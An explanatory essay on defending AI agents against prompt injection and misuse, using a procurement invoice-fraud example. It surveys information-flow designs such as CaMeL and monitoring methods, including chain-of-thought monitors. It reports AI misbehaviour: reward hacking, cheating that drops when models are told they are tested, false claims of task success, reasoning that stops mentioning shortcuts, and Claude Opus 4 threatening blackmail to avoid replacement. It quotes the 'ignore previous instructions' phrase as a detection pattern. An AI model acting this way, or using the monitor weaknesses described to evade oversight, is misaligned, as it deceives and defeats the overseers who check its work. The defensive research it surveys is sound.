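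Separation of duties requires two parties to agree before an action can go ahead, just as a bank's safe-deposit box needs two keys. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it because no single deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. The agencies suggest dividing agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that reads suppliers' emails isn't the one that pays the suppliers.

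In a simple form of least privilege, a model reads the task description and picks the tools the agent will need before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that this filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 6.5% on 76 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material. The agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. The same method did worse in *NOMOS* (2026), where 11.8% of attacks succeeded and the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 20.8 percentage points. The filter chose tools once per task and removed some that the task needed. *NOMOS* proposes a system that turns a company's written policies into checks on each tool call. With that system, no attack succeeded, and the share of harmless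 tasks completed fell by 8.3 points.

### CaMeL and the separation of instructions from data

These limits determine which tools an agent can use, but an attacker's text can still influence how it uses them. Information-flow designs track where each piece of data came from and stop untrusted data from deciding which actions run. The best known is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to use two language models, one that plans without reading untrusted text and another that reads it but has no tools.

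Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts fit together. If an employee asked the procurement agent to pay an invoice from a supplier called Acme, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

1. The planning model reads the employee's request and writes a short program. The program opens the invoice, extracts the order number and amount, compares them with the purchase order and approves the payment if they match. The planning model hasn't seen the invoice.
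2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to the second model, known as the quarantined model. This model returns a value in a fixed format, such as a number.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
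5. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool examines the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. A policy might refuse to pay any account number that came from an email.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the contract archive to a stranger, the planning model never receives it. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no email tool and can only return a wrong value.

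Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. It can be written as

$$\text{calls}(u, d) \in \text{Paths}(\pi_u) \quad \text{for every } d$$

where $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is everything the tools return, $\pi_u$ is the program written from the request and other trusted information, and $\text{Paths}(\pi_u)$ is the set of tool-call sequences that the program allows. An attacker may control part of $d$ but can't change $\pi_u$. If the program pays when the amounts match and otherwise emails the buyer, a false invoice can affect which of these happens, but it can't add another action.

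The guarantee covers the choice of actions but not the values that go into them. Girrens and Wang (2026) give an example in *SPA*. On Monday, a user asks an agent to save the details of an Acme invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent follows the right steps but pays the attacker. CaMeL relies on its policies to catch this. Their system, also called SPA, stores each value's label with the value, so the account number still counts as untrusted on Tuesday. They tested it on linked requests, the kind of test that Chu had found missing, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

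All of these designs trust the user's request and the planning model. Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures, in which the model's own aims are wrong. If training has left the planning model inclined to skip delivery checks, it will write a program without them, and the interpreter will run that program as written. The same happens if the company asks for zero late payments. Information-flow designs therefore address only one of the three routes to a rogue agent, while withholding a permission or capping spending works against all three.

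### Later designs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planner works step by step and can read the results of its tool calls, but it loses permission to take consequential actions once it has read untrusted text. To keep that permission, it can leave the text in a sealed variable and have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about it, such as a yes-or-no question. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model.

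CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, relies on CaMeL writing its whole program in advance. Software can list the paths through a short program, though not everything a language model might do. CaMeLoT checks the program's paths against the company's rules before any tool runs, and if one breaks a rule, it prompts the planner for a better program. It can therefore enforce some rules that a monitor of a single run can't, such as requiring every incident ticket to be closed eventually. Because it simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

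Peters-Gill and colleagues find that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. One agent may pass on untrusted text as part of its instructions to the next, which then treats the text as trusted. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source has this weakness, even if CaMeL protects each agent separately. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels.

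In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the attacks that succeeded without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no protection, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. They warn that these results don't show the models are immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model. Still, the benchmark can no longer show much benefit from these defenses for the strongest models.

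### What the protection costs in completed tasks

The first accounts of how CaMeL affects an agent's task performance were favourable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described its performance as "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) reported that it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, though their reference list attributes the figure to a different paper.

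Later tests gave lower figures. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policies. It also reports similar results for TypeGuard, another group's system, on tasks in the messaging service Slack. Girrens and Wang made the same comparison for SPA.

| System and tasks | Harmless tasks completed, checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
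| CaMeL, banking, with GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, banking, with MiMo-v2.5 (Garby and colleagues) | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, Slack (Garby and colleagues) | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| SPA, single requests (Girrens and Wang) | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests (Girrens and Wang) | 62.5% | 35.3% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks in a similar rerun but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The people who ran these CaMeL tests were presenting competing systems, so they had less reason than CaMeL's developers to tune it. But SPA's own designers report a fall of the same size.

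The losses have two causes. One is that CaMeL has to write a program for handling documents it hasn't seen. This suits tasks like emailing a named report to a manager, where the steps are the same whatever the report contains, but not tasks like doing whatever is due today on a to-do list. Peters-Gill and colleagues isolated this loss by running CaMeL without policies on multi-step professional tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve. It is still large for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to these agents, which kept at most 57% of their original performance with larger models.

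The other cause is the policies, and better models may not help much there. In the reruns by Garby and colleagues, two different models both ended up at exactly 37.5% once the policies were on. Girrens and Wang explain that their checks mostly rejected plans in which outside data fed into an important action, and many legitimate tasks consist of that. For the £40,000 invoice with new bank details, a policy against using account numbers from emails stops the criminal but also the honest supplier who really has changed banks, because the policy, like a monitor reading the log, can't distinguish the two cases.

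Allowing exceptions is one way to recover these tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori whose planner can mark particular outside data as acceptable before reading any of it. With its checks on, Randori completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing the exceptions stopped the attack but also caused some legitimate tasks to fail.

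Muruaga's access checks lowered task completion by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions and by 13.9 points otherwise, a smaller drop than most information-flow designs cause. They also miss more, because they examine the type of each action rather than the origin of every value.

A value can also come from a trusted source and still be wrong, for example if the supplier file lists both Acme Ltd and Acme Tools and the agent picks the wrong one. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested 50 such attacks, with a wrong recipient, file or web address. A system that compared each value with the user's request blocked every attack and completed every harmless task. A CaMeL-style check also blocked every attack but completed only 68% of the harmless tasks. However, the test gave the first system a perfect statement of the user's intention,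 which in practice someone would have to write.

### The procurement agent under strict limits

Suppose the company rebuilds its procurement system along these lines. One agent reads invoices and has no other powers. Another approves payments by naming a purchase order, and the payments system takes the amount from the order and the account number from the supplier file. The payments system also refuses any order without a delivery record. Neither agent can edit the supplier file, and an employee has to telephone the supplier before changing its bank details. If the software works as designed, the frauds divide as follows:

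| Attempted fraud | Under the new limits |
|---|---|
| A contract contains a hidden order to pay a stranger | Impossible, because the system pays only accounts in the supplier file |
| A criminal takes over a minor tool and tries to alter contracts | Impossible, because the tool's own account can't edit them |
| A thief uses a credential stolen last week | Impossible, because it has expired |
| A supplier bills above the agreed price | Impossible, because the order sets the amount |
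| An agent under pressure to avoid late payments skips the delivery check | Impossible, because the payments system makes the check |
| A criminal sends new bank details from a supplier's real mailbox | Possible if the employee skips the call |
| A supplier delivers worthless goods and the warehouse records a delivery | Possible |
| An employee raises an order with a friend's firm for goods nobody needs | Possible |

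The new limits make many frauds impossible, including some that no monitor could reliably detect from a log. Most of the remaining frauds would also deceive a careful human clerk. But the limits also remove most of the agent's discretion. An agent that can only name an order for the payments system to check does little that a conventional program couldn't. ASD's ACSC and its partners accept this conclusion, and advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks because they may carry less risk. A company that wanted an agent to handle disputed invoices or unusual suppliers would have to give it back some discretion.

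### Harm done with access the task needs

The main objection to access limits is that they can't stop an agent from misusing powers that its job requires. In Muruaga's results, 60.4% of InjecAgent's 510 direct-harm attacks, which often take a single action, still succeeded. Muruaga acknowledges that the design limits which powers an agent can use and in what combinations, but doesn't check whether an individual permitted action is right.

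The 60.4% comes from a test that relied mainly on forbidden combinations of actions. In another test, Muruaga also compared each action with a declared purpose for the session, and inserted the attacker's tool call directly so that the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. Only 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Fourteen of those used the same type of action as the task, such as creating a calendar event when the user had also asked for one. Declaring a purpose therefore helps when an attack looks different from the task, but it can miss an attack that looks similar, such as a bad invoice among legitimate ones.

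Supporters of access limits reply that a company can limit the damage even when it can't prevent the misuse. They propose spending caps, a second approval for large payments, and a preference for reversible actions.

A daily cap on the payments an agent can approve limits losses whatever the agent's motive. A cap of £50,000 would still allow a £40,000 fraud, and the possible loss grows the longer fraud goes unnoticed. If the first sign is a supplier's reminder 30 days later, the company could lose £1.5 million. A lower cap would reduce that figure but block more genuine invoices.

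A second approval helps if the second approver knows something the agent doesn't. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for decisions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. But a second agent that reads the same invoice will probably make the same mistake. An employee who telephones the supplier provides an independent check, though people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. The approval must also apply only to what the person saw. In Muruaga's design, each approval is valid once, for one exact action with fixed details, so an agent can't use approval for one payment to make another.

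Being able to undo an agent's actions helps mainly with money and records. Tallam and Miller propose letting agents read open data freely, requiring confirmation for changes inside the user's own environment, and requiring stronger approval for irreversible steps such as bank transfers. The company could also hold each payment to a new account for three days. But once an outsider has read a confidential contract, no delay can make it secret again. Lampson also noted that a leak usually leaves no sign, while bad work leaves evidence in its results.

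The reply is therefore reasonable for small and frequent payments, where a company can estimate its worst loss and decide to accept it, but weak for secrets and for single decisions that could do serious damage. The six agencies seem to agree, since they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the procurement agent. Even for payments, caps and delays depend on someone discovering the theft. A three-day hold, for example, saves the money only if someone finds out within three days that the account belongs to a thief.

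## The case for watching what an agent does

People who favour monitoring point out that spending caps and payment delays depend on someone noticing the fraud. The jobs a company most wants an agent to do, such as settling a disputed invoice or finding a new supplier at short notice, require access that the agent could also use to do harm. As long as the agent has enough access to be useful, some misuse will be possible, so the company has to detect it early enough to stop or reverse it.

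Agents are easier to monitor than people because a company can log everything they read and write. Software can then check the whole log, whereas an auditor checking human accountants would take a sample. Monitoring can also disrupt honest work less than an access limit does. A policy that refuses any account number from an email turns away honest suppliers along with criminals, but a monitor can hold the same payment for an hour while somebody checks it.

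The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, says that developers can't yet guarantee how agents will behave, so a core safeguard is a monitor that blocks an action before it does harm. It adds that the monitor is now often a language model itself.

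A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither rate is much use without the other, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every harmless case.

The two £40,000 payments, one to an honest supplier and one to a criminal using the supplier's mailbox, have identical logs, so a monitor that works only from the log has to flag both or neither. Flagging both is still useful if an employee gets the alert and telephones the supplier.

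### Fixed rules and decoys

The simplest monitor checks each action against conditions written in advance. A rule for the procurement agent might raise an alert whenever a payment goes to an account whose details changed in the past 30 days. This rule flags both payments. It needs only the recorded dates of the change and the payment, and anyone who gets the alert can see why it was raised. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest a similar rule that would hold requests to delete logs until a person approved them. That would have stopped the patching agent from clearing the firewall logs for a malicious employee.

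A rule misses whatever its writer didn't think of. For example, the rule about new bank details doesn't catch a supplier who keeps the same account but delivers worthless goods.

Rules also do much worse when they have to judge language. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) tested monitors on 1,000 messages like those that agents might exchange while planning a trip. Half were attacks, such as hidden instructions or attempts to extract data. An AI model, Grok 4.7, wrote all the messages to the researchers' guidelines, so no agent misbehaved spontaneously. Four text patterns, which matched phrases like "ignore previous instructions", flagged 26% of the attacks and 10% of the harmless messages. They caught 130 of the 180 attacks that the researchers had rated easy and none of the other 320. The harmless messages they flagged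 all contained one of the phrases, for example because they quoted an attack. The test was hard on the rules, since an attack's difficulty rating largely reflected whether it contained such phrases. Even so, the result is a reason to write rules about dates, amounts and accounts where possible, and to use another method to judge wording.

A decoy is a special kind of rule: the company plants something, such as a password to an unused account or a file on a supplier that doesn't exist, and treats any use of it as an alarm. False alarms should be rare because no legitimate task requires using the decoy. But a decoy reveals only an agent that strays from its task. Both £40,000 payments concern a real supplier and a real invoice, so neither would trigger the alarm.

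Researchers also use decoys as tests, by giving an agent a task with a tempting way to cheat and counting how often it does. The results depend on whether the model treats the situation as real. A LessWrong post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one trap task in 34% of runs without being told to. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

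This was a couple of days' work on a single trap, and the post calls it very tentative. If it holds up, good behaviour around decoys is weaker evidence about newer models than about older ones. Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the other traps in the collection, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task that wasn't designed as a trap. A company that uses decoys at work has some advantage over a tester, because its agents spend most of their time on real tasks, which makes a decoy harder to recognise.

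### Baselines of normal behaviour

A statistical monitor flags departures from what an agent usually does, which is difficult because agents vary so much from run to run. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, approached this by looking for short sequences of tool calls that stay the same even when the complete runs differ. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools records each call, its input and its result. The monitor doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning.
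2. From a collection of normal runs, software sorts the tools into levels. A tool may lead directly only to tools on the next level down. Tools on the same level can run in either order.
3. The software cuts the runs into short units that respect those levels, and summarises the conditions under which each unit makes sense.
4. For a new run, the monitor first checks the order of the calls. If the order is acceptable, it checks whether the content fits together.

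A run $\mathcal{P}$ is normal only if it passes both checks:

$$\text{Normal}(\mathcal{P}) = \text{Struc}(\mathcal{P}) \wedge \text{Sem}(\mathcal{P})$$

Here $\text{Struc}$ checks order and $\text{Sem}$ checks content. In a clinic, an agent that recommends a department before looking up the patient's symptoms fails $\text{Struc}$. An agent that makes the usual calls but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails $\text{Sem}$.

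One of the two test scenarios was corporate procurement, with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. The monitor reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of abnormal runs that the monitor flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With 300 abnormal runs, a score of 0.96 means at most about 25 misses and false alarms combined. In the other scenario, a clinic, the monitor scored 0.93.

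These are very good results, but the researchers constructed the abnormal runs. Each one broke either the order of the calls or the consistency of their content, the two things the monitor checks. The test therefore shows that the monitor can detect departures from routine, which is easier than detecting harm. It is more persuasive that the monitor also flagged runs from an exercise in which a technology company's security staff attacked the company's own agents.

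For both £40,000 payments, the five calls come in the usual order, the price matches and the goods have arrived, so a baseline would probably pass both. If suppliers rarely change banks, the fourth call might be unusual enough for the baseline to flag both. A baseline would work better against an agent told to eliminate late payments, because approving a payment without checking the delivery record breaks the usual order.

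Comparing an agent with its past behavior works only if the agent was behaving properly while the monitor learned. If the agent never checked deliveries during the six months used as a baseline, the monitor would treat the missing check as normal. In the design by Liu and colleagues, further runs can add relationships between tools but can't remove any that the software has already found. One bad run among the examples would therefore loosen the definition of normal until someone rebuilt it.

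Some baselines ignore content and only count or time events. Gosmar and Dahl tested one that looked for bursts of messages, repeated questions and unusual lengths. On 100 synthetic conversations, it flagged 40 of the 50 hostile ones and 25 of the 50 harmless ones. In all 25 false alarms, somebody had a good reason to ask the same thing more than once. A buyer asking repeatedly about a late delivery would produce much the same pattern as an attacker asking repeatedly for passwords.

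### Comparing the agent's account with its actions

Many agents write a plan before they start and a report when they finish. A monitor can compare these with the action log and flag any action that the plan doesn't explain or any reported step that never took place. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved version before it acts, and using several independent monitors to check agents' reports against system logs.

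Comparing what an agent says with what it does is an easy way to catch the procurement agent that claims to have checked a delivery when the log shows no lookup. It doesn't catch a bad plan that the agent carries out faithfully. For both £40,000 payments, the plan might be to check the invoice, update the supplier's bank details and pay. The agent does exactly that and reports it truthfully, so the monitor passes both.

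Agents do give false accounts even when nobody built them to. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied what it calls false success, in which an agent ends by claiming to have done a task it has not done. It compared two ways of flagging these runs for human review on tau2-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. One was a small statistical model based on word frequencies in the transcript. The other was a language model acting as judge, and the best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was not shown the agent's closing message.

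| Share of runs sent for review | False successes found by the word-frequency model | Found by the best AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |

Picking 10% of the runs at random would find 10% of the false successes on average, so the judge did barely better than chance. The statistical model was also faster, taking about a thousandth of a second per run while the judge took four seconds.

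Half of the runs that the statistical model flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms. Combined with the 72% detection rate, this implies that about 7% of all runs were false successes and that the model flagged about 5% of the other runs. The study recommends using the model to choose which runs people should review, and considers neither method precise enough to trigger action without human review. The model was also trained on runs from a single benchmark, so a company would need a collection of its own runs with known outcomes to train an equivalent.

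An agent's account can mislead people too. While skimming runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice read Fable 5.2's explanations, found them convincing and concluded that the grader had a bug. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The model's explanations used slightly different numbers from its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. A reviewer in a company could make the same mistake by judging whether a report sounds reasonable instead of checking its claims against the log.

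### AI models that review whole transcripts

A language model used as a monitor can read a complete transcript and judge whether anything in it looks wrong. The main advantage is that nobody has to list the possible kinds of misuse first. The model usually receives the user's requests, the tool calls and the results, and returns a verdict or a score. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alert or blocks the next action.

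*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a monitor as a pair, $(M, P)$, in which $M$ is the reviewing model and $P$ is the prompt describing what to look for. The researchers removed the agent's private reasoning from the transcripts, so the monitor had only what an outsider could observe. In their tests, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well with a variety of basic prompts. The choice among leading models may therefore matter less than a company expects.

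The transcripts themselves probably matter more. In one of the study's collections, the typical transcript had about 4,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with one tool call per agent message. In another, it had about 21,800 tokens, with 2.6 calls per message, and the scheming was more often spread across several steps. A reviewer of the longer transcripts has to connect events that are far apart and may each look harmless.

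The broadest comparison of AI reviewers comes from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and matched each with an acceptable response to the same request. This makes the test a fair one, since a reviewer can't score well by learning that certain topics are suspicious. They measured two error rates:

$$\text{Miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{False alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{TN + FP}$$

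$TP$ is the number of bad examples that the reviewer caught, and $FN$ is the number it missed. $TN$ is the number of good examples that it passed, and $FP$ is the number it flagged. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate.

Some of the bad examples came from existing collections of harmful answers and insecure code. For others, the researchers planted a misleading cue in a question and kept the cases where a model answered correctly without the cue but incorrectly with it. To get examples of specification gaming, they gave models flawed incentives without telling them to cheat, and included an example only if two experts agreed that the model had gamed the task. Most of the misbehaviour was therefore provoked, which puts it somewhere between a scripted attack and a spontaneous one.

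Across 22 models, reviewers that missed less generally raised more false alarms. Models with openly available weights missed considerably more than commercial ones. Yang and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 153,581 examples of acceptable behaviour and of misbehaviour that is fairly easy to produce. It got better at recognising similar offences, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to strategies absent from its training data. This weakens the main attraction of an AI reviewer, because a company can't assume that training one on known frauds will help it catch new kinds.

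An AI reviewer has a reasonable chance of flagging both £40,000 payments, because new bank details in an email are a well-known sign of invoice fraud and its training data will have included many accounts of it. It can't flag only the fraudulent payment, except by luck. If the criminal had carelessly written an email unlike the supplier's earlier ones, the reviewer might have noticed, provided the log stored the email's text.

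### Reading the agent's written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and a monitor can read it for signs of intent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group from across the field, argued for this kind of monitoring. They described systems that "think" in human language as a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last.

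Early results were strong. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, a language model read the reasoning of agents working on programming tasks and looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. Reading the reasoning was far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. A weaker model could also monitor a stronger one, as GPT-4o did with o3-mini. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) gives figures for one hack, in which the agent ended a program's tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The agents had learned to cheat in training without being asked to, as agents on real programming work might.

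The agent's reasoning doesn't help distinguish the £40,000 payments, because the agent believes the email in both cases and would write the same thoughts about an honest supplier and a criminal. Reasoning is more useful for telling a careful agent from one that would have paid whether or not the goods had arrived. Even when both agents leave the same log, the second might write that the delivery record doesn't matter as long as the payment is on time.

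An agent that misuses its access may not mention it in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers slipped hints about the answers into questions and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match. According to Naru News, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only one time in four on average. A hint is easy to use without comment because the model has nothing to work out, whereas a fraud that takes several steps of planning should be harder to leave out. Even so, an incriminating sentence in the reasoning is better evidence of misuse than the lack of one is of good behavior.

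Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by not mentioning it. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

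| Over the course of the run | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was becoming more honest, even as its solutions showed more signs of cheating. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, made the model stop discussing them.

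A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have caught 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start of the run and 63.6% by the end, so it would still have been useful. But if the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects a similar rise in shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A company that buys its model from a developer can't tell from the agent's log whether such a penalty affected the model's reasoning in training, so it has to ask the developer. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

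OpenAI had found something similar the year before. In *CoT Monitoring*, rewarding an agent for reasoning that satisfied a monitor improved its behaviour when the training pressure was light. Naru News reports that when the researchers penalised another agent's reasoning, it cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning. Both companies' results suggest using an agent's reasoning to find misconduct, but not basing the reward on that reasoning.

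Even a developer that follows this practice may find the reasoning less informative as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what their reasoning contained when asked to. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily keep a plan out of it. OpenAI was less optimistic by November, when *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined two warning signs. The first is how much control a model has over its written reasoning, which can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that other models wrote. The second is how much a model can work out without writing anything down, which increases as the underlying model gets better at predicting text and with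 some design changes. OpenAI calls these imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

Developers do not always know how much control a model has over its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist. Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties that make agents monitorable in UK AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. They find that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

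The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

$C$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is the output and $H$ measures uncertainty, so the quantity is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model isn't rewarded for writing reasoning that a monitor would approve. Bakker and Anwar tried this training on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, including one that had been trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from models whose reasoning hadn't been damaged. But the developer has to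 do the training, so a company using a commercial model can benefit from it but can't apply it itself.

### Monitors that follow messages between agents

When several agents work together, the evidence of misuse may be spread among them. Suppose one agent reads a contract and passes the supplier's details to a second agent, which updates the supplier file, and a third pays the invoice. Each agent's log is short and looks sensible on its own. Gosmar and Dahl propose a separate monitor, called a Sentinel, to read the messages that agents send each other. The Sentinel reports to a second component, the Coordinator, which decides how to respond and can, for example, cut off an agent or withdraw its credentials.

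Where the monitor sits determines what it can do:

- Beside a single agent, it can check that agent's messages quickly, but the company needs one for every agent.
- At a gateway that all messages pass through, it can block a message before delivery, at the price of some delay and of stopping all the agents if it fails.
- As a listener that receives copies, it can follow the whole conversation without slowing it, but by the time it raises an alert the other agents have the message.

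Gosmar and Dahl built a listener and tested it on the same 1,000 messages that most of the text patterns had missed. They used two small language models that run on a laptop, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, first alone and then together with the text patterns and the behaviour check. The combined version flagged a message if any of the three did.

| Monitor | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
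|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 alone | 84% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 with patterns and behaviour check | 84% | 17% |
| Qwen3 alone | 43% | 2% |
| Qwen3 with patterns and behaviour check | 55% | 12% |

Extra monitors helped only when they could find attacks that the language model missed. The text patterns caught nothing that Gemma 4 had missed and added 27 false alarms. With Qwen3, the extra checks found 59 more attacks and raised 47 more false alarms. A better arrangement let the two most reliable patterns flag messages by themselves and left the rest to the language model. With Gemma 4, this gave the same results as the model alone, and 89 of the 1,000 messages no longer needed the model's slower check.

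Much of the gap between the two models came from the threshold. Gosmar and Dahl chose a new threshold for Qwen3 using half of the messages and tested it on the other half, where its detection rate rose from 40% to 69% while false alarms rose only from about 2% to 4%. Changing the threshold takes an afternoon, so the first result alone would have been a poor reason for a company to reject Qwen3.

Gemma 4 caught all 100 attempts to extract data and 47 of the 50 attempts to misuse a tool, but only 160 of the 200 hidden instructions and 68 of the 100 messages with false or unsupported content. It was also poor at classifying what it caught, flagging 44 of the 50 messages in which one agent posed as another but putting only 8 in the right category. This matters if the category determines the response, such as whether to cut off an agent or cancel a stolen credential. Each check took about nine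 seconds on the laptop, which is acceptable for a listener but too slow for a gateway on a busy system. Larger models on better hardware should be faster and more accurate.

The test covers only part of the proposal. The 1,000 messages came from 946 conversations, so nearly all of them stood alone, and Gosmar and Dahl did not test for agents working together towards a harmful end. A monitor of the whole conversation ought to be most valuable against that kind of misuse. A message monitor also can't observe everything. Chu argues that a safeguard at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another, and a false entry in one agent's memory may not appear in any message until the agent acts on it.

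In the case of the £40,000 invoice, the contract-reading agent's message contains the same new account number whether the supplier or a criminal sent the number, so a Sentinel would treat both payments alike. It could do better if the criminal used the same account twice. Two unrelated suppliers moving to one account number in the same week would look suspicious to a monitor that had both messages, even though each change would look ordinary to the agents handling that supplier.

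## The case for training and inspecting the model itself

Access limits and monitors do not change an agent's aims. If training has left the procurement agent inclined to skip delivery checks, a daily payment cap reduces how much money it can lose, but the agent will still skip checks on payments the cap allows. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says of the company's own models that containment and monitoring can catch a harmful action but do not change its cause in the model.

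People who take this view want developers to shape a model's aims in training, then check those aims by examining the model's internal activity while it works. A fix to the model reaches every customer who uses it. Inspection might also show whether an agent paid an invoice because the goods had arrived or would have paid anyway. A log can't show this, but a model that pays because the goods have arrived must differ internally from one that would pay regardless.

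### The 2025 blackmail experiments

Much of the evidence begins with *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes them as stress tests in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model handles a company's email and is instructed to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails it reads show that the company is about to shut it down and that the engineer in charge is having an affair. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's earlier finding that Claude Opus 4 would often threaten to reveal the affair if its replacement went ahead.

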